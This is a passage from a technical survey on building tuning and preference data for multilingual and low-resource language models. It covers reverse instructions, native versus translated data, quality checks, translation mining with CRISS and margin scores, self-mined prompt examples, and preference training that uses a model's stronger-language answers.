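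Köksal and colleagues compared several of these models on a translated exam-style test in 31 languages, where guessing scores about 25%. Okapi scored 28.8%, mT0 31.5% and Aya 101 37.3%. Their model, which used the same base model as mT0 and Aya 101, scored 36.0% with about a tenth as many training examples as Aya 101. A fifth of their dataset came from existing task collections, so reverse instructions alone don't explain the score.

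They also tuned separate models for ten languages, including Lao and Scottish Gaelic. Adding reverse instructions to translated examples raised average classification accuracy from 35.1% to 37.2%, though the combined sets were also larger. The models' open-ended answers beat human-written ones only 3.4% of the time without the reverse instructions and 3.8% with them, so the better data did not make up for a weak base model.

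Most developers of open models don't publish their tuning data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out. Cohere's report on Tiny Aya, a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters for 70 languages, describes in unusual detail how Salamanca and colleagues made theirs. For each language, they compared two translation models on a sample, scored the results automatically, and used the better one. If an English example had a good response, they translated both the prompt and the response. Otherwise they translated only the prompt, had three models (Gemma 3, Command A and DeepSeek-V3) answer it in the target language, and used Command A to combine the best parts of the answers. Using several models helps because a model that is fluent in one language may be clumsy or inaccurate in another.

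Salamanca and colleagues report that Tiny Aya improved on the best models of similar size for languages of West Asia and Africa. But in an outside test, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya performed worse in low- and mid-resource languages than other models of up to 9 billion parameters. Some of those models are more than twice its size, and the test measured linguistic ability, which depends heavily on pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about the tuning data.

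Other recent projects also mix sources:

- *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) teaches Tiny Aya to reason in more languages with translated English reasoning examples. It adds ordinary multilingual instructions so that the model doesn't lose its ability to write in those languages.
- *BYOL* (2026) uses native examples where they exist, fills the gaps with translations from five high-resource languages, and keeps some English.
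- *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combines native bilingual material with Google translations of public instruction sets, and treats the translations as useful but imperfect.

### Native and translated data compared

The main controlled comparison is by Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. They took the native Spanish, Russian and Chinese pairs from the Aya Dataset (3,854, 423 and 3,944) and translated equal numbers of its English pairs into each language, once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's Command R. They then tuned eight base models on each set, one language at a time. The table averages the results for the four largest models, and for the two translators:

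| Test | Native data | Translated data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer in a passage (translated test) | 29.8% | 21.6% |
| Exam questions written in Chinese | 58.0% | 55.5% |
| School mathematics (translated test) | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| Open-ended questions (translated), graded from 1 to 5 by GPT-4 Turbo | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Native data made no difference in mathematics but a large one in finding answers. The gap appeared even larger on open-ended questions, but it mostly disappeared when Command R+ graded the answers or when the questions were native. Because the gap depended on the judge, it is weak evidence that users would notice an advantage.

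Translated data could be worse because of translation errors or because the English originals don't cover local subjects. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese pairs into English and back, which kept their Chinese subjects but could introduce translation errors. Models trained on these pairs scored 0.3 to 4.8 points higher on the Chinese exam questions than models trained on pairs translated from English, in all ten combinations of model and translator. In Russian, where the sets were much smaller, they scored higher in only six of ten.

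Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation errors. In their Chinese results, both seem to matter. For the same four models, accuracy averaged 58.0% with native data, 56.9% after the round trip and 55.5% with data translated from English. The subjects of the examples therefore account for a little over half of the 2.5-point gap, and translation accounts for the rest.

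They also found that a learning rate 100 times lower closed the gap on several tests, but this may not be much of a remedy. At that rate, all three datasets gave nearly identical scores, probably because the models learned little from any of them. The Qwen models' accuracy on native Russian questions also dropped sharply.

None of the three languages is low-resource. In Swahili or Wolof, translators make more mistakes and base models know less about local subjects, so both causes could have a larger effect. *LuxInstruct* suggests that native Luxembourgish responses are better than machine-translated data and could train better models.

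Sainz and colleagues compared instructions translated into Basque with English ones, not with ones written in Basque. They trained the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1 on 3.5 billion tokens of ordinary Basque text, together with a million English instructions, their Basque translations, or both. About 1,680 Basque speakers then compared the models' answers. The three versions scored 1038, 1050 and 1050 respectively, with margins of error of about 13 points, while the original Llama scored 722. With that much ordinary text, translating the instructions made little difference. But few low-resource languages have that much clean text, and a developer without it depends more on the tuning examples.

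For the 2,000 Swahili pairs, it makes sense to translate mathematics and other tasks that don't depend on local knowledge, and to pay native speakers to write about subjects that English examples don't cover. Reverse instructions can add more local content if the developer cleans the texts first.

### Checks before training

Software should run first, so that native speakers don't spend time on examples that a program can reject.

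1. **Format.** Code, commands, numbers and paragraph breaks should match the original. *TildeOpen LLM* describes checking numerals, paragraph structure and final punctuation in this way. A very short or very long translation is also suspicious.
2. **Language identification.** The developer checks the instruction and the response separately, and removes pairs in the wrong language or identical to the English. Responses that consist of code or numbers need an exemption.
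3. **Duplicates.** Exact matching misses pairs that differ by a word or two, so the developer also compares how many short word sequences two examples share. Templates and stronger models both tend to produce near-duplicates.
4. **Back-translation.** A different translator turns the Swahili into English, and the developer compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing "not" or a skipped sentence. It doesn't reveal unnatural Swahili, because a word-for-word translation often comes back as perfect English.
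5. **Overlap with the test set.** A Swahili training example can be a translation of a test question without sharing a word with the English version. The developer should compare the English originals before translating. Dolly, a popular set of English instructions, needs particular care. The Wolof project translated it for training, while Singh and colleagues took test prompts for 101 languages from it.
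6. **Review by a native speaker.** The reviewer reads about 100 random pairs and marks whether each instruction makes sense, whether the response answers it, and whether both sound natural. If 10 of the 100 have serious faults, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%.

Training and test data can also share a translator's style without sharing any questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a Greek mathematics test translated by the same family of models that had written the training examples. With the machine-translated questions included, a tuned model appeared to beat the original model by 0.6 points, but on 250 questions translated by people, the original model was ahead by 1.1 points. A developer who translates training data with one model should therefore test on human translations, or at least on translations from an unrelated translator.

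The native speaker should review each instruction together with its response. For the Wolof models, two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences for meaning and for the quality of the Wolof. Such ratings help to judge a translator, but they can't show whether an instruction still matches its response. If the faults cluster in one type of example, such as programming or wordplay, the developer can drop that type. If they are spread across all types, the translator is the likely cause, and replacing it will probably cost less than correcting 2,000 pairs by hand.

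## Mining translation pairs with the model's own representations

Translated examples and reverse instructions both depend on a translation program, and most translation programs learn from parallel data, which is scarce for low-resource languages. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* points out that the existing collections often come from the Bible or from the publications of multinational organisations. Mining means searching ordinary text for more translation pairs. For example, a Nepali and an English news site may have covered the same flood, and some sentences in the two reports may mean the same thing.

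To find translation pairs, software turns every sentence into a vector and looks for close vectors in the other language. Earlier systems computed these vectors with models that had learned from parallel data. CRISS, a 2020 method by Tran and colleagues, instead starts with mBART, which learned without parallel data, and alternates between using it to mine pairs and training it on those pairs.

### Sentence vectors from mBART

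The starting model, mBART, has an encoder that turns text into vectors and a decoder that writes text from them. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained it to restore damaged text. They took passages of up to 512 tokens, replaced short runs of words with a marker until 35% of the words were gone, and shuffled the sentences. "The river flooded the village. Two bridges collapsed." might become "Two ___ collapsed. The river ___ village." The decoder had to write the original passage, given a marker for its language.

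The training text ranged from 301 gigabytes of English to 1.6 gigabytes of Burmese, and all 25 languages shared the same parameters.

The encoder produces one vector $h_i$ for each of a sentence's $n$ tokens. Tran and colleagues averaged these vectors and scaled the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}, \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

These vectors matched 57% of sentences with their correct translations before any training on parallel data. The figure was 72% between Russian and German and 58% between Korean and Romanian. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so the model can't have relied mainly on shared spellings. Tran and colleagues leave open why restoring text produces such similar vectors across languages.

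They then trained mBART to translate between Japanese and English on 223,000 sentence pairs. Retrieval accuracy rose by an average of 27 points across all combinations of the 15 test languages, though most combinations included neither Japanese nor English. Learning to translate between two languages had made the vectors less dependent on language in general, which suggested that a model could improve itself if it found translated sentence pairs on its own.

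### Why raw similarity is not enough

The simplest way to mine translation pairs is to match each sentence with its closest neighbour in the other language and keep the pair if its cosine similarity is above a threshold. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, showed why this works poorly. A French sentence listing farm products such as tea, rice and silk had a similarity of 0.818 to an English sentence listing different crops. Another French sentence had a similarity of only 0.737 to its correct translation, so any threshold that kept the correct pair would also keep the wrong one.

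The other neighbours show which match to trust. The next three English sentences were almost as close to the list of farm products, at 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, because lists of crops all resemble each other. For the correctly matched sentence, the next candidate was far behind at 0.499. Artetxe and Schwenk therefore divided the similarity of a pair by the average similarity of its neighbourhood. CRISS uses the same score:

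$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_x + m_y)}, \qquad m_x = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u \in N_x}\cos(x,u), \qquad m_y = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w \in N_y}\cos(y,w)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two sentences in different languages. $N_x$ contains the $k$ closest vectors to $x$ in the language of $y$, and $N_y$ contains the $k$ closest vectors to $y$ in the language of $x$. Tran and colleagues used $k = 5$. The mean similarity of $x$ to the vectors in $N_x$ is $m_x$, the mean similarity of $y$ to the vectors in $N_y$ is $m_y$, and the denominator is the average of $m_x$ and $m_y$.

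Suppose a pair has a cosine similarity of 0.80, and the average similarities in its two neighbourhoods are 0.70 and 0.60. Its score is $0.80 / 0.65 = 1.23$. Another pair has a higher similarity of 0.82, but both its neighbourhoods average 0.80, so it scores only $0.82 / 0.80 = 1.03$. A threshold of 1.06 keeps only the first pair, although cosine similarity alone would rank the second higher.

Artetxe and Schwenk tested the margin score on a standard mining task in which only 2% to 3% of the sentences had a translation. For English and German, with the best threshold for each method, cosine similarity found 75% of the true pairs, and 79% of the pairs it selected were correct. The margin score raised these figures to 94% and 95%. They trained their encoder on parallel data, so the result supports the scoring method but is weak evidence of how accurately mBART mines.

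A relative score also makes it easier to use one threshold for many languages. *WikiMatrix* (2019), which mined Wikipedia in 1,620 language pairs, describes how difficult it is to choose a single cosine threshold for all of them. However, the margin score penalises a sentence with many paraphrases in the collection, because several good translations raise the neighbourhood average. Artetxe and Schwenk expected this to be rare and mostly harmless.

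### The training loop

Each round of CRISS has four steps:

1. The current model's encoder computes a vector for every sentence. Tran and colleagues used up to 100 million sentences per language from a cleaned web collection. They had only 4.8 million in Nepali and 3.3 million in Burmese.
2. For each pair of languages, search software finds every sentence's five nearest neighbours in the other language.
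3. The pairs with the highest margin scores go into the training set if they are above a threshold. The thresholds were between 1.04 and 1.07, and the exact value made little difference.
4. The original mBART trains on the pairs from all the languages together, in both directions, for up to 20,000 steps. A marker at the start of each translation identifies its language.

The newly trained model then computes the vectors for the next round. Tran and colleagues ran three rounds.

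Mining all 25 languages against each other would involve 300 language pairs. Mining each language against only four pivot languages (English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese) reduced the number to 90. Nepali and Kazakh sentences, for example, were matched with English but never with each other. Each pair still took eight graphics processors 15 to 30 hours, so a round of mining all 90 pairs took about 11,000 to 22,000 processor-hours.

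Each round of training restarts from the original mBART so that the model doesn't overfit to noisy pairs. Many first-round pairs are wrong, and a model that continued from the first round would keep what it learned from them. After a restart, the model learns only from the newer, presumably cleaner set. Errors can still carry over, because the second-round pairs are mined with the first-round model. Tran and colleagues do not report a comparison with continued training, so it isn't clear how much the restarts help.

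"Cross-lingual Retrieval for Iterative Self-Supervised Training" describes CRISS as using only unlabelled data. However, the margin threshold and learning rate were chosen by measuring translation quality on validation sentences, which requires reference translations. A developer without reference translations would have to use fixed values. The threshold had little effect, which suggests that fixing it would lower translation quality only slightly.

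### What three rounds achieved

BLEU, the usual measure in these experiments, compares a machine translation with a human one. It calculates what share of the machine's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the human translation. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on the language and the test, so it is safest to compare systems on the same test.

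The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. The last column comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained mBART on existing parallel data without mining:

| Translation from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | mBART with parallel data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 6.7 | 12.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 (564,000 pairs) |
| Sinhala | 6.0 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 13.7 (647,000 pairs) |
| Kazakh | 7.4 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.4 (91,000 pairs) |
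| Gujarati | 11.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 0.3 (10,000 pairs) |
| Burmese | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 28.3 (259,000 pairs) |

For Nepali and Sinhala, mined pairs were about as useful as more than half a million existing ones. For Kazakh and Gujarati, which had far fewer existing pairs, mined pairs were much better than the existing ones. Burmese is a clear exception, and its small collection of sentences can't fully explain why, because Gujarati had only slightly more. The two groups of scores come from different software, so small differences between them mean little.

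Translation into Nepali improved too, but only from 2.6 to 5.5. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's translation models for 1,600 languages, describes the same imbalance in much newer models. They often understand a low-resource language but cannot write it reliably, and an assistant needs to do both.

Most of the improvement in sentence vectors came in the first round. When Tran and colleagues tested how accurately the model found the English translation of a Kazakh sentence, the original mBART scored 35.1%, rising to 67.7%, 74.6% and 77.9% after the three rounds. LASER, an encoder trained on parallel data, scored only 17.4% in Kazakh but beat CRISS, which uses no parallel data, in the other 15 languages tested.

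The third round raised average retrieval accuracy across the 16 languages by less than a point, and accuracy fell slightly in five of them. Kazakh retrieval improved while translation from Kazakh got worse, so better sentence matching doesn't guarantee better translation. Developers should measure both after each round and keep the best model, which may not be the last.

### Pivot languages and multilingual training

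Tran and colleagues compared one pivot language (English), two (English and Spanish) and all four after a single round. Translation and retrieval improved slightly on average with more pivots, but going beyond two added little. This fits the Japanese-English experiment, in which one pair of languages improved all the others. The evidence is not strong, though. A NeurIPS reviewer called the comparison inconclusive because the results for four pivots varied erratically between languages.

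Training on many languages at once seems to matter more. Tran and colleagues trained 48 separate models, each translating in one direction between English and another language, and one joint model on all the same pairs. The joint model was generally better, especially at translating into English.

After one round, a model pretrained on only English and Romanian translated from Romanian better than the 25-language model did (32.2 BLEU against 27.9). After two rounds it scored lower (35.0 against 36.5), although it still matched sentences slightly more accurately. The 25-language model could learn from mined pairs in many languages, which apparently made up for its lower score after the first round.

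Some of these gains persist after training on existing parallel data. When Tran and colleagues trained the final CRISS model on existing pairs, it beat mBART trained on the same pairs in 26 of 34 directions, by an average of 1.8 BLEU. Without Gujarati, the average gain falls to about 0.9. The final Gujarati score was 18.0, down from 23.7 with mined pairs alone, so training on only 10,000 existing pairs appears to have made the model worse at translating Gujarati.

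### Near-matches that training can entrench

Mining tends to retrieve sentences that are similar but not equivalent. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a sentence meaning "I want to live in Canada" is matched with "I want to live in the US". The two countries' names appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close.

Margin scoring doesn't reliably catch this. If the English collection contains no sentence about wanting to live in Canada, the one about the US may be far closer than any other candidate and get a high score. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to translate "Canada" as "the US" and to give the two names more similar vectors, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round. Restarting from the original mBART doesn't remove the problem, since the wrong pairs are in the new training set.

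Tran and colleagues warn developers about such errors but do not measure how common they are. BLEU would hardly reveal them, because a translation that names the wrong country still shares most of its words with the reference. In an assistant's training data, the same kind of error could replace one medicine with another in an overdose warning. Software can compare the numbers on both sides of a pair, but checking the names of people, places and medicines requires a bilingual list or a native speaker.

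### Larger mining projects

Meta used mining on a much larger scale for its 2022 translation model, which supports about 200 languages. *No Language Left Behind* describes a training mix of public parallel data and mined pairs. A smaller version of this mix, used for experiments, covered 53 languages and had 864 million translation pairs, ranging from 40,000 for the smallest combination of languages to 186 million for the largest. OPUS, a public archive of parallel data, has a collection based on Meta's mining, with 148 language pairs that include English and 1,465 that don't.

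Meta mined with separate encoders called LASER3, described in *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* (2022), rather than with the translation model's own vectors. Each encoder covers a small group of languages and learns from a teacher model to produce vectors compatible with those of the other encoders, so adding a language doesn't require retraining everything. For Wolof, the share of test sentences matched with the wrong translation fell from 21% with the older LASER to 6% with LASER3. CRISS as published could not have helped with Wolof, Swahili or any other language of sub-Saharan Africa, because none of them is among mBART's 25 languages.

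Mined collections still contain many errors. CCMatrix, a large web collection, was built by comparing every sentence with every other, regardless of where each came from. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which examines Sinhala and Tamil data, calls CCMatrix highly noisy for this reason. CCAligned, which was built by matching whole documents and then looking for sentence pairs within them, is cleaner but still needs careful filtering.

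Margin scores can do some of that filtering. Artetxe and Schwenk scored 64 million English-German pairs from a web crawl and kept the best 10 million. A translation model trained on these reached 31.2 BLEU, compared with 30.1 for a model trained on 17 million pairs chosen by one of the crawl's own filters. In a low-resource language, though, there may not be many pairs left after filtering.

More recent evidence suggests that mining adds little to a model that already has a broad training mix. Alastruey and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two mixes, only one of which included mined pairs, for the same number of steps. They scored the translations with chrF++, which resembles BLEU but mainly compares short sequences of characters. With mined pairs, the average score across all languages for translation into English rose from 42.09 to 42.16. Scores for the lowest-resource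 languages rose by 0.2 points for translation from English and did not improve for translation into English. Greek and Turkish, however, each gained more than a point.

Back-translation, in which a model translates real text into another language to create a training pair, helped much more. In a separate experiment with the same Llama model, it raised scores for the lowest-resource languages from 20.0 to 24.3 when translating from English, and from 38.2 to 41.3 when translating into it. This is probably because mining needs both a sentence and its translation to exist in the collection, while back-translation needs only the sentence. The experiments had different baselines, so their gains are only roughly comparable.

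Shared representations were still useful as a filter in the back-translation experiment, where Alastruey and colleagues kept a machine-translated pair only if its two sentences had similar enough vectors. They also suggest that mining would find more pairs if it used pivots other than English, for example by matching Spanish directly with Portuguese. They didn't test this, because all their mined pairs included English.

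### Languages with almost no text online

Mining can't help a language that is barely written on the web. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, estimate that large-scale mining works reliably for only about 200 languages. Linguists have written grammars and dictionaries for thousands more, often with example sentences printed beside their translations. Meng and colleagues converted scanned books into text, then used a model that reads both text and page layout to identify the pairs. They extracted pairs for 20 languages, with an average of 2,578 per language.

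Putting up to 512 of these pairs in the prompt improved the average chrF score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B for translation into the 20 languages from 14.5 without examples to 30.3. For Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, the score rose from 8.4 to 39.2. Only Dogri's score did not improve, probably because the automatic conversion from the books' phonetic spelling to the modern script was poor.

The same pairs were much less useful as training data. Training a version of Meta's 200-language model on the extracted pairs lowered its average score from 36.7 to 21.2 across nine languages it already supported. As with Gujarati, a small set of real pairs made a capable translator worse. A developer with only a few thousand pairs should therefore try them as prompt examples before training on them.

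### Finding examples for a prompt

A language model can also produce its own translation examples. El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *Effective Self-Mining of In-Context Examples for Unsupervised Machine Translation with LLMs*, did this with base models, fewer than 1,000 ordinary sentences in the target language and lists of common words. To translate from English into Yoruba, for example, the procedure would be:

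1. The model translates common English words into Yoruba and back. Pairs that survive the round trip are candidates, and the ten with the most similar vectors become examples for a second, better attempt.
2. With these word pairs in its prompt, the model translates English sentences word by word. The result is ungrammatical Yoruba that keeps much of the meaning.
3. The model sees some of these sentences as examples, with the rough Yoruba as the input and the original English as the output. It then translates real Yoruba sentences into English.
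4. Each real Yoruba sentence and its new English translation form a pair. Software discards pairs whose vectors are too dissimilar, then picks the eight whose wording is closest to the sentence that needs translating.

The third step gives the model examples that pair bad Yoruba with good English, so it practises writing good English. In the finished pairs, a person wrote the Yoruba, and any translation errors are in the English. The model therefore has natural Yoruba to imitate when it later translates into Yoruba.

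Across 288 combinations of languages, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 41.8 with its own examples and 42.2 with human translations chosen in a similar way. (These are spBLEU scores, a version of BLEU that compares word pieces.) The average hides large failures in some low-resource languages:

| Translation from English into | No examples | Self-mined examples | Human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
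| Italian | 56.6 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Somali | 9.0 | 23.0 | 32.1 |
| Amharic | 4.7 | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| Assamese | 8.2 | 5.5 | 37.3 |

In Assamese, the model did worse with its own examples than with none, although it translated far better with human examples. The word-by-word stage probably caused much of the drop. Its quality correlated strongly (0.78) with the final score in low-resource languages, and it scored only 5.2 in Assamese. The filter used vectors from a separate model that doesn't cover every language well, so it is also least reliable for the languages with the worst pairs.

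Human translations on the wrong subject can be worse examples than self-mined ones. For English to Yoruba, human translations from the same source as the test scored 26.2, self-mined examples 22.6, and human translations from a different web collection 14.1. The ordinary Yoruba sentences used for mining also came from the test's source, which favours the self-mined examples. A developer would therefore need ordinary text that resembles what users will ask about.

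### From translation to assistant behaviour

Tran and colleagues tested CRISS only on retrieving and translating sentences, not on following instructions or refusing harmful requests. The later mining projects also measured translation. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that developers could build multilingual assistants on top of their models, but did not train one.

Mined pairs don't match requests with good responses. If one side of a pair is "How do I reset my password?", the other side is the same question in Nepali, so the model learns to translate the question rather than answer it. For a harmful request, too, the correct output is a faithful translation. Heavy training on such pairs could weaken an existing assistant's tendency to answer or refuse requests, unless the developer mixes in instruction data.

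Mining is more likely to help behavioural alignment indirectly than directly. A better Nepali translator can produce better Nepali versions of English instructions and refusals to use as training examples. This works only if the translator translates well into Nepali, and CRISS scored 5.5 BLEU in that direction. Mining could also help directly if bringing a model's representations of two languages closer together made it refuse in one language what it already refuses in the other, but showing this would require evidence from models that already refuse.

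To test for a direct effect, a developer could train two versions of an English-trained assistant further, one on English instructions alone and the other on the same instructions plus mined English-Nepali pairs. Both versions would then answer the same ordinary, harmful and harmless requests in Nepali. If only the version with mined pairs refused more harmful requests, without refusing more harmless ones or giving more unusable answers, the pairs would have improved its behaviour as well as its translation.

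## Training weaker languages from the model's own answers

CRISS improved a translation model by training it on sentence pairs it had found itself. An assistant can also supply its own training data, because it usually answers better in some languages than in others. Suppose it gives good advice about candle wax in English and poor advice in German. It can translate its English answer into German, and training can then favour the translation over its original German answer. Nobody has to write or grade a German answer, because the one translated from the stronger language is probably better. The English answer won't always be better, and the less often it is, the less the model can learn this way.

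### Preferring answers translated from English

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, first measured the gap in the 8-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 100 requests from 0 to 10, and the English answers averaged 9.60. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 chose between the translated and the direct answer for 100 requests in each language:

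| Language | Answer written directly | English answer, translated by the model | GPT-4 chose the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

The Russian and Japanese grades are low partly because the model often answered in English. The signal in Spanish is weak. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 57% runs from about 47% to 67%, so the rule might be no better than chance.

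Yang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 requests in English, Spanish, French, German and Russian. For the request about candle wax, a round works like this:

1. The model answers the request in every language.
2. It translates its English answer into German. For the German request, the translation becomes the preferred response and the original German answer the rejected one. The other languages work the same way.
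3. It translates one of its other answers, chosen at random, into English. For the English request, the original English answer is preferred and the translation is rejected.
4. The model trains on all the pairs, then answers the requests again to produce pairs for the next round.

The training combines DPO with a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

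Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred response and $\alpha$ is a constant. DPO alone can lower its loss by making the rejected response less probable, without making the preferred one more probable. The second term directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

Yang and colleagues compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on the model's translated English answers. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on open-ended requests:

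| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| After one round | 30.1% | 21.8% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| After two rounds | 34.1% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 16.0% | 19.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.9% | 19.0% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

Most of the advantage over fine-tuning was in English. In the other four languages, fine-tuning averaged 17.4%, one round of preference training 18.6%, and two rounds 19.2%. English probably improved because preference training includes rejected translations as a contrast, which fine-tuning lacks. Russian and German gained the most in the first round, and some of that gain must come from answering in the right language more often.

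The method also helped in languages outside the training set. One round raised accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 16.2 points in five such languages, including Swahili and Bengali, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.9. Llama 2 7B, a weaker starting model, gained less in absolute terms. Over two rounds, its average win rate rose from 3.4% to 7.2%, and its win rate in Russian rose from 0.3% to 4.5%, which is still very poor.

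The training signal weakens as the model improves. After the first round, GPT-4 chose the translated answer less often in German and Russian because the direct answers had improved. The labels that mark the translated answer as better are then wrong more often, and the model learns less from later rounds.

### Reusing English preferences

A developer can also keep the comparison within one language and use English only to train the grader. Several studies from 2024 suggested that this could work. Li, Yong and Bach found that training models to prefer non-toxic English text also reduced toxicity in other languages. Dang and colleagues studied preference training in 23 languages and found that its benefits transferred between them. Wu and colleagues showed that a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses, could be trained on preferences in one language and then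 guide training in another.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) combined such a reward model with the assistant's own answers. They machine-translated 20,000 English requests, mostly about coding, reasoning, mathematics and general chat. The assistant wrote 64 answers to each request in each language. The reward model, built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B but trained only on English preferences, then scored the answers.

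The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response. The rejected response was the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. If 64 Danish answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the rejected response is the one scoring nearest to 4, even if another scored 1. Earlier work in English had found that this moderate gap trains a model better than the widest possible one.

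DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores all Danish answers too low, as long as it ranks them correctly against each other. The reward model was 88% accurate on a standard test in 23 languages, but Zhang, Basirat and Elliott did not measure how accurately it ranked responses in each language they trained on.

They evaluated the method in 14 European languages, all in Latin script. Seven were in the main experiments (Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish tested transfer to languages outside the training data, and Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh served as low-resource cases. The models were EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, and the small Tiny Aya. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, the average changes over the seven main languages, after joint training on all of them,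 were:

| Training data | EuroLLM | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Translated responses from the original dataset | −6.3 points | −7.5 points |
| The model's own highest-scoring answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Preference pairs from the model's own answers | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The first two rows used supervised fine-tuning. Counting both joint training and separate training for each language, preference pairs improved EuroLLM in 10 of 14 cases and Tiny Aya in 7 of 14. (The text of *CROCO* gives 11 for Tiny Aya, but its table of results shows 7.) The pairs clearly did much less damage than fine-tuning, but this may be partly because the learning rate for fine-tuning was 40 times higher. A rate that is too high can make a model lose abilities whatever the data.

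The gains were larger on open-ended requests. With a Qwen model as the judge, EuroLLM beat its original version in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and Tiny Aya beat its original version in 56% to 66%. The judge and the reward model both descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, so they may favor some of the same kinds of answers. With a judge from Mistral, EuroLLM still won in all seven languages, but Tiny Aya's win rate ranged from 47% in English to 55% in Spanish. The Mistral judge was less accurate on a standard test, so the true effect could be nearer to either judge's results.

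EuroLLM also beat its original version in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh after separate training in each. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, joint training on the seven main languages raised its test scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points. These results are weak evidence about Amharic or Khmer, where the model writes worse and the reward model probably ranks less reliably.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that a model has to learn from its own answers. EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points when it trained on preference pairs from its own answers and 0.2 points when it trained on pairs from Tiny Aya, a difference too small to prove much. The supervised fine-tuning results support the conclusion better. EuroLLM kept its average score after fine-tuning on its own best answers but lost 6.8 points after fine-tuning on Tiny Aya's.

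All these pairs came from the model before training began. In online training, the model writes new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores them. On Danish tests, offline training raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points and the gain lasted, while with online training the score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's biases. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and online training used only 16 answers per request.

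### Ranking four answers across two languages

An ordinary preference pair for a Swahili request doesn't teach the model how a good answer in English compares with a bad one in Swahili. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, put both languages in a single ranking, called Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization. For a request in Swahili, the order is:

1. the good answer in Swahili
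2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in Swahili
4. the bad answer in English

A good answer thus ranks above a bad one in either language, and between answers of similar quality the user's language wins. The loss covers all six pairs that the four answers can form:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\sum_{i \text{ above } j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

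The score $s_i$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable answer $i$ has become since training began, as in DPO. Each logarithm in the sum is the DPO loss for one pair. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the good Swahili answer. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ sets how much each pair counts:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\left(\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right)$$

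$G$ is a value assigned to each place in the intended order, and $d$ is how many places apart the model currently ranks the two answers. Suppose the values are 7, 3, 1 and 0, and the model already has the order right. The good Swahili and good English answers are one place apart, so their weight is $4 \times 0.369 = 1.48$. The good and bad Swahili answers are two places apart, so their weight is $6 \times 0.131 = 0.79$. With these values, training pushes the model hardest to answer in Swahili rather than English.

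The answers came from an existing English preference dataset, and GPT-5 translated 3,000 examples into each language, so this is not strictly self-training. The ranking could also be built from a model's own answers, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

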